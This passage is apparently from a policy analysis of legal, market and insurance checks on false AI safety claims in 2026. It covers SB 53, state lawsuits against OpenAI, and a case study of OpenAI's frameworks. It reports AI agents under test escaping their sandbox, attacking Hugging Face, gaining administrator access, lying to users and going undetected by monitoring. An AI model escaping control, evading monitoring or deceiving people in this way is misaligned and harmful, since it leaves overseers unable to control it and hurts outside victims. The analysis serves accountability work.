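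Like SB 53's ban on false statements, civil liability can encourage companies to say less. Courts often dismiss general praise such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do" as too vague for anyone to rely on, so a company's lawyer may prefer publishing such praise to publishing a test score.

### Claims that ChatGPT is safe to use

Most of the lawsuits against AI developers concern harm to people who used a chatbot, or to people attacked by those users. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, reliable and adequately tested. Florida also objects to messages telling parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers, because OpenAI allegedly knew that the chatbot could give advice on crime and self-harm.

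OpenAI replied that it has built protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026)). That answers the charge of indifference better than the charge of deception, because a company can have real safeguards and still exaggerate them. The case went to federal court, but in September a judge returned it to state court, ruling that Florida's claims belonged there (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

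On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main allegations are that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI said that no system can be perfect and that its protections lead the industry, and it asked for rules covering every AI company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits.

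Coordinated action by states can cost a company billions of dollars. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). California would have to prove 18,000 violations of SB 53, each fined at the maximum, to collect as much.

OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in San Francisco. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Other families have sued over a drug death and a mass shooting. Plaintiffs in such cases usually argue mainly that the design was dangerous or the warnings inadequate, and they support this by alleging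 false assurances of safety. Some use OpenAI's safety documents to show who was responsible. In a *Complaint* (2026) filed in April, an anonymous San Francisco resident identified the OpenAI Foundation as the body that set up the company's risk-management framework and published its rules for how models should behave.

OpenAI's defence in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University could affect many other cases. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also claims that the constitutional right to free speech protects it, which a victim's widow disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

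The argument about products has some merit, because courts developed product liability for physical goods, and a chatbot's output varies with every conversation. But in May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on either question.

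### Claims about catastrophic risk

Florida's complaint also covers OpenAI's work on the gravest dangers. It alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and replaced months of safety testing with one week. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and the team responsible later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, but gave it only 1 to 2 percent. Proving that OpenAI broke this promise would be much easier than disproving a claim that safety is central to its mission, since the company's records should show who used which chips.

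On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards while the case continues. Its attorney general argues that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Florida cited several intrusions by OpenAI's agents and used the company's own calls for restraint against it. It wrote in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

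The eight states allege that OpenAI gave people a false impression of adequate safety testing while its agents hacked other companies and lied to users. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Some of the states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, so a judge applying such an order would have to decide how much doubt to accept, a decision OpenAI now makes itself.

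The broadest case began on 12 November, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's unfair-competition law and public nuisance. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

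The nonprofits base much of their case on safety statements that they accept as true. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The falsehood it alleges is closer to an omission, in that the companies do not disclose that they have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they describe.

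The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair-competition law must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. A harder question is whether a judge will halt development that the legislature chose to regulate through disclosure.

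Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to stop warning the public. American evidence law already deals with a similar problem. A plaintiff cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant made a product safer after an accident, because allowing that evidence would discourage repairs. A legislature could likewise limit how plaintiffs use the risk warnings it requires developers to publish, without protecting false reassurances.

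None of these suits appears to allege that a developer wrongly judged whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. Claims about everyday safety are easier to bring because they have identifiable victims and chat logs that a jury can read. A suit over everyday harm might still expose a false threshold claim by accident, since the same staff may run the tests for both and the same executives may approve the release.

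### Private enforcement of SB 53

Members of the public cannot sue for SB 53's penalties when a developer makes a false safety claim. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature traded away liability provisions during negotiations and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

California's unfair-competition law generally lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that another statute forbids, even if that statute gives no private right to sue. This may allow private suits over violations of SB 53, but no court appears to have decided the question. The plaintiff could win at most a court order and a refund, not damages. They would probably also have to show that they spent money because they believed the developer's claim, and few people subscribe to a chatbot because of its biological-risk tier.

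Like whistleblower suits, a private right to sue would let enforcement continue when the Attorney General does nothing. Developers would object that competitors and campaigners would bring weak cases, and that the threat of suits would lead them to write vaguer safety documents. Limiting the right to having false claims corrected would reduce both problems, because nobody could profit from a weak case and the developer could end most suits by publishing an accurate statement.

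### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes this rule for the most capable models, treating their development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Victims would not have to prove which precaution the developer should have taken. The rule also gives developers more reason to test their models. Under negligence, a bad test result can become a plaintiff's strongest evidence, so a developer may prefer not to run the test. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it ran the test, so it gains by learning of the danger early.

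Critics of strict liability object that a careful developer would pay for harm caused by a criminal, and that the cost could discourage useful products or the free release of models. Victims would also still have to trace the harm to a model. In the earlier calculation, firms worth between 186 and 433 took proper care under the negligence rule but not under strict liability, so switching to strict liability could make some firms less careful unless they also carried insurance.

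Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, since nobody could collect full compensation after the catastrophe itself. A judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. This limits how much of the larger risk a small case could cover.

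The European Union has adopted a milder version of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume the defect if the company refuses. In a dispute over a safety claim, withholding test logs would therefore no longer help the developer.

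Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem by having an insurer cover harm that the developer could not pay for. Suppose the firm worth 100 must insure the whole harm of 1,000, and the insurer sets the premium at the expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, spending 2 on care brings a premium of 70, for a total of 72, while spending 15 brings a premium of 40, for a total of 55, so the firm now spends 15. If the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is, it must charge the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm spends nothing on care. The chance of an accident then rises to 10 percent, from 7 percent without insurance.

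So a requirement to carry insurance needs the same inspections, audits and records as the other backstops. An insurer that bases its premiums on a developer's unchecked claim about a safety threshold could make developers less careful.

American nuclear power offers a model for insuring large risks. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident all of them pay into a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Federal law limits their liability beyond that, so the public still bears the risk of the worst disasters. AI insurers would have less experience to work from and fewer developers to share the cost. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe. A legislature could still require insurance for the first few billion dollars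 of harm, which would compensate many victims and give insurers a reason to check developers' claims. It would need regulation to address the risk of greater harm.

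## Using pressure from investors, customers and insurers

Investors, customers and insurers can penalise a company for a false claim without going to court. Investors can pay less for its shares, customers can buy from a rival and insurers can charge more for cover. These losses add to F, the total penalty, by an amount that depends largely on whom the false claim harmed.

### Cheated investors and polluted strangers

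*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied the 585 firms that American federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm, and most firms paid none. But the firms lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

Part of that fall corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted that correction and the legal penalties investors could expect. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning the profits a firm loses when customers, suppliers and lenders offer it worse terms.

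| Cause of the fall | Share of the loss | Loss per $1 of false value |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the price | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.71 |

A firm that had inflated its value by $100 million would therefore lose that sum and roughly $300 million more, mostly through lost reputation. The estimate for reputation may be too high, because it is a remainder that also includes the effect of anything else investors learned from the news, for example that the managers were incompetent. The sample also contains only firms that the authorities caught.

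*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters, by contrast, lost about as much in market value as they paid in legal penalties. The paper covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measures unusual movements in each firm's share price over the two days around the first press report. The main figures here come from a summary that Mirova, an asset manager, published under the paper's title. First reports of an allegation cut share values by an average of 1.69 percent. Legal penalties, documented in 148 cases, averaged 2.26 percent of the violator's market value, while the average fall in share value was 0.62 percent. Fines and clean-up costs could therefore explain the whole fall. When cases that first became public at settlement were excluded, about a fifth of the loss remained to be attributed to reputation, and that remainder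 was not distinguishable from zero.

Those data are old and come from a single newspaper's coverage. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result, then repeated the analysis with more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty. Fines had risen in dollars but fallen relative to firms' market values.

The usual explanation is that markets punish firms for cheating the people they trade with. An investor who bought shares because of false profits will doubt the next set of figures and demand a discount. But someone who lives downstream from a polluting factory has no business to withdraw, and the factory's customers still get the product they paid for. In the accounting study, firms lost more reputation if they relied heavily on implicit contracts, which are promises that trading partners expect a firm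 to keep but no court would enforce.

Accounting fraud and pollution differ in other ways too, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. In 2017, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo compared cases in which British regulators penalized financial firms. They found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but they found no such loss when it hurt third parties.

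### Press releases that worked on employers

Publicity can still change how firms treat people who are not customers or investors, if those people can pressure the firm in some other way. In 2009 OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment, since whether a penalty falls just above or just below it is close to chance.

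After an OSHA press release about one workplace, others within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. The Norwegian importers who received a letter about future audits did not respond this way, perhaps because the letter didn't name or harm anyone.

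The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. So the people at risk were also people the employer had to bargain with, which fits the pattern in the other studies. OSHA also had to inspect a workplace and prove a serious violation before it had anything to publish, so press releases can amplify the effect of detection but not replace it.

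### Who would react to a false threshold claim

If a developer falsely reports that a model is below a biological-weapons threshold, the people at risk are mostly those who have no dealings with the company. Its customers get a better model four weeks early. Evidence from pollution cases suggests that investors would mark the shares down by roughly what they expected the company to pay in fines and damages. SB 53's fines would barely affect the share price.

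False claims about cyber offence and loss of control may carry a larger market penalty than false claims about biological weapons, because they would affect trading partners more directly. Nobody appears to have measured this difference, but a bank that uses AI agents on its own systems has good reason to care whether the developer lied about the agents' tendency to evade control. Business customers might also wonder whether a company that misreported its safety tests was telling the truth about data security.

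Employees have power over an AI developer, much as the unions do over employers, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and within days the company reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. But the board had dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it, so the staff used their power against the body meant to supervise the company. Many employees also own shares, so they lose money if a launch is delayed.

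In principle, the market penalty would not have to be large relative to a developer's value. In the earlier example, removing a $200 million gain took an $800 million penalty at p = 25 percent. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion when the company filed to sell shares. The penalty is less than a tenth of 1 percent of that valuation, far below an ordinary day's movement in a share price.

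A loss of that size would barely affect the executives who make the decision. One who owned $500 million of shares would lose about $415,000 if the falsehood came out, or about $104,000 on average if the chance of that were 25 percent. If launching on schedule earned that executive $3 million, the average net gain would still be about $2.9 million.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

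Selling shares to the public turns some strangers into trading partners with legal rights. Several leading developers did so in 2026:

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google (through Alphabet) and Meta | Listed for years |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed in June, raising $75 billion |
| Anthropic | Listed in November, raising $81.3 billion |
| OpenAI | Filed confidentially in June; does not appear to have listed |

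CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives the sums that SpaceX and Anthropic raised. OpenAI said in June that it had not decided on the timing of a potential stock market debut (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Anthropic's registration statement, the document that American law requires before a public sale of shares, contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

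The length of a company's IPO filing is a poor guide to how much an outsider can check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but its other proposals for pacing frontier development depend on the whole industry joining in. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing covers dangers to shareholders thoroughly but barely covers dangers to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Securities law was never meant to produce such a document, since it requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor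 would consider important. A danger to the public qualifies only if it could also affect the company's value.

A false statement that does qualify exposes the company to much more than SB 53 does:

| | False statement in the registration statement | False statement to investors afterwards | False statement under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | Plaintiffs must prove intent or recklessness | Excused if honest and reasonable |
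| Who can sue privately | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | People who traded while the price was distorted | Nobody |
| Upper limit | What buyers paid in the offering | Investors' losses | $1 million per violation |

The SEC can also sue. If Anthropic's registration statement contained a false safety claim, and its discovery pushed the shares 1 percent below the offering price, buyers of the $81.3 billion of shares could together claim about $813 million. But the shares jumped on their first day, so they would have to lose that gain before falling below the offering price.

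Companies usually phrase safety judgments as opinions, and the US Supreme Court explained how to treat those in *Omnicare* (2015). An opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts that conflict with what a reader would assume about its basis, but it is not unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that said it believed its model was below a threshold, without having run the tests in its own framework, would be in much the same position.

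Warnings can mislead as well. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling. A developer that warns investors that its models "may" evade monitoring should therefore check whether any already has. But an accurate warning protects the company, since investors cannot easily complain about a danger they read about before buying.

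Until recently, AI companies risked little by talking about catastrophe, and a commentary in The State of AI argues that doing so even helped Anthropic stand out as the careful developer. Once a company is listed, it can be held liable for the same statements. Its chief executive must certify its periodic reports, and an insider who exposes a fraud on investors may receive an SEC reward. Congress could extend these rules to claims about safety thresholds by requiring listed developers to include those claims in their annual reports.

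### Cases over exaggerated AI claims and false safety claims

American authorities have so far pursued mostly small companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines completed purchases that the founder had attributed to AI. In such cases authorities must prove that the AI did not exist or did not do the work, which is far easier than proving that a model is dangerous.

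The case against Evolv Technologies came closer to involving a safety claim. Evolv sold AI-based scanners to schools, and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had exaggerated their ability to detect weapons. Under a November 2024 settlement, Evolv had to stop making such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The right to cancel is a useful remedy for regulators to copy because it gives customers an easy way to act on what they have just learned. Earlier that year, shareholders had sued Evolv over similar statements.

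The case against Boeing is the best example of regulators using securities law against a false reassurance about other people's safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company publicly said the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew that part of the flight-control software posed an ongoing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the charge that it had misled investors, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. Neither admitted the allegations. Boeing's penalty was 200 times SB 53's maximum for one violation, but it came after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

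Shareholders who sue over safety claims often lose. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over Tesla's statements about its driver-assistance systems. No shareholder suit over whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework appears to be on the public record yet.

### Investors who want a faster release

Shareholders may also push a developer to take more risk. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a more powerful model, analysts might criticise Anthropic as slow and too safe, even if it had judged the danger correctly. Quarterly results immediately show the cost of a four-week delay, whereas a false threshold claim may never be discovered.

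Anthropic's structure limits shareholders' influence. The company warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control indefinitely through a special class of share. He calculated in October that the company had $131 billion on hand. With that much cash, it can ignore unhappy investors for a while, but its computing commitments are several times larger, so it will probably need their money again.

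### What buyers can demand

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a large customer can ask for evidence before it pays. It could make a contract depend on an outside evaluation, require notice of any change to the model, or reserve the right to end the contract if a safety claim proves false. In their standard terms, developers usually promise very little about what a model will do, so a customer has to negotiate for these rights.

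Governments buy enough to set such terms. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to write testing and monitoring into contracts for high-impact AI. A memorandum that December told agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards, but its purpose was to make the models' answers truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither memorandum requires developers to prove that a model is below a catastrophic-risk threshold.

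Adding that condition would make it much easier for an insider to bring a suit like Kevin Berich's against MORSECORP, in which damages can reach three times the government's loss. California could also write the condition into its own contracts without amending SB 53.

Customer pressure works only if the buyer is willing to leave. In 1999, Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk found that the largest military suppliers lost much less market value than smaller ones when a fraud investigation became public. A government that depends on two or three AI developers may be equally reluctant to drop one. It may also use its purchasing power for other purposes. SAN notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company had sought limits on military uses of its model. Developers could reasonably conclude that caution can lose them government business.

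### Exclusions, new policies and false applications

Many insurers have responded to AI by declining to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves a business to bear its own losses, which may make the business more careful. But it doesn't help establish whether a developer's claims are true, because the insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it does not carry.

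New AI policies require more inspection. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from malfunctioning AI tools in 2025, and it assesses each system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. These products mostly serve businesses that use AI, and they cover everyday failures such as a chatbot's bad advice. Insurers can learn to price these failures from experience, but they have no record of AI catastrophes.

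Developers' own insurance cover appears to be small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower.

Insurance law also penalizes false self-assessments. An insurer can usually cancel a policy from its start if the customer obtained it with an important false statement. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. After hackers attacked the manufacturer, Travelers found that only the firewall had this protection. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the manufacturer without cover for the attack.

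If a developer made a false threshold claim in an insurance application, the insurer could refuse to pay. That risk is a serious deterrent for ordinary losses. After a catastrophe, a refusal would mainly hurt the victims, because the developer might have no money left to compensate them. A policy could avoid this by requiring the insurer to compensate victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

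### Scorecards

Several organisations publicly grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans.

The best evidence on whether such grades change behaviour comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models.

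| Edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 41 |

Between the first two editions, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. This suggests that a scorecard can get companies to reveal new information, at least when someone asks for it directly. Most of the gain had disappeared by late 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions by then, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but individual companies also became much more secretive. Customers did not noticeably leave the companies with low scores.

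Scorecards that rely on published documents can also give a false claim as many points as a true one. A developer could raise its grade by publishing a detailed account of tests its staff never finished. A better scorecard would keep a record of each developer's threshold claims, compare them with what outside testers and later incidents revealed, and lower the grade of any developer whose models repeatedly proved more dangerous than it had reported. Insurers and large customers could then use that record when setting premiums or negotiating contracts.

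## A worked case: California and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 a non-profit watchdog and California's Attorney General both challenged OpenAI's account of its own safety practices. The dispute is the fullest test so far of how the backstops work on an AI developer, although no court has ruled on any of it.

### An ambiguous safeguard

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without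 those safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping a required safeguard would break the law.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

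OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it to its own model and explained the rule's meaning only when it released the model. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A legislature could require ambiguous safety frameworks to be read against the developer in the same way, which would encourage developers to clarify their rules before releasing a model.

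The Midas Project had only published documents, which pointed to a possible conflict between the framework and the release but did not show what OpenAI's autonomy tests had found. OpenAI responded to the complaint with a public explanation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action under SB 53 appears to have followed.

### A framework in May and an attack in July

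In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI wrote in it that it runs models in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) "with restricted egress by default", which limits their connections to the outside. It applied the framework's risk assessments to models it had released, but only "in some cases" to models it used internally.

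In July, agents running on models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in a blog post on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026), and by 22 July OpenAI had said publicly that its models were responsible.

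According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The May framework lists the ways OpenAI expects to learn of incidents, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Automated monitoring should have detected this incident first. Self-reporting depends on a developer noticing incidents as well as being honest about them.

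The attack does not by itself prove that the sentence about sandboxes was false. OpenAI may have restricted the agents' connections "by default" and failed to foresee a way around the restriction. To settle the question, an investigator would need records of how OpenAI set up the test environment.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly analysis lists what counts, and the July attack fits none of the categories clearly:

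| Critical safety incident | Does the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No; the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
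| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

LawAI agrees that the first three categories do not apply and is far from sure that the fourth does. An agent that exploits a flaw in its test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone. OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a cybersecurity test, but not to break into another company, so lawyers could argue over whether the exception for tests applies. The state would also have to show that the attack revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

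On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, according to Mission Local.

Legislators had created part of this gap. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. That description fits the July attack much better than the enacted categories do. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have signed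 SB 1047.

A narrow definition protects the state from a flood of trivial reports. But OpenAI later told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Even if they had all happened in one year, reporting each loss of control would have meant fewer than two reports a week. American nuclear plants must report many kinds of safety failure within 60 days, even if nobody is hurt.

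The reporting duty also relies on self-assessment, since the developer first decides whether an event qualifies. Under SB 53, the state may pass a filed report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first weigh risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public may never see them.

The regular summaries that large developers send the state might not reveal an escape during testing either, because they cover only risk assessments. A developer that never assessed the risk of escape would have nothing to include on it.

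### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor these models for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major AI developer to call for changes to it. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so the proposal addressed a problem shared by several companies.

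OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and expose that outsider's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, but some other incidents in the state's complaint would not. In one, OpenAI's agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. This may not have put any outsider's information at risk, but an agent that can take over its developer's systems is a serious warning about loss of control.

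Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have amended the reporting duty.

### Missing risk tiers

On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under its May framework for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through safety reports and its frameworks.

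OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which suggests it was not trying to hide every danger. But the framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project pointed out, and the July attack had made that danger the most urgent.

The May framework gives OpenAI some defense. In it, OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI may therefore not have broken a promise just by leaving out the tier numbers. Publishing no loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend, because SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments and their results with each new model, and OpenAI had promised to publish details of its assessments when a model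 launches.

OpenAI may also have reduced its liability under SB 53, intentionally or not, by dividing its commitments between two documents. It made only the May document its official framework, so it could argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework does not violate the law. California could reply that OpenAI said the two documents "together" set out its practices. A legislature could prevent this dispute by treating every published safety commitment as part of the official framework.

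Anyone who compared the May framework with the safety reports could see that the reports left out the tiers. But the Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed the models' tiers internally or skipped the assessment. As in February, OpenAI denied the allegation and is not known to have been penalized.

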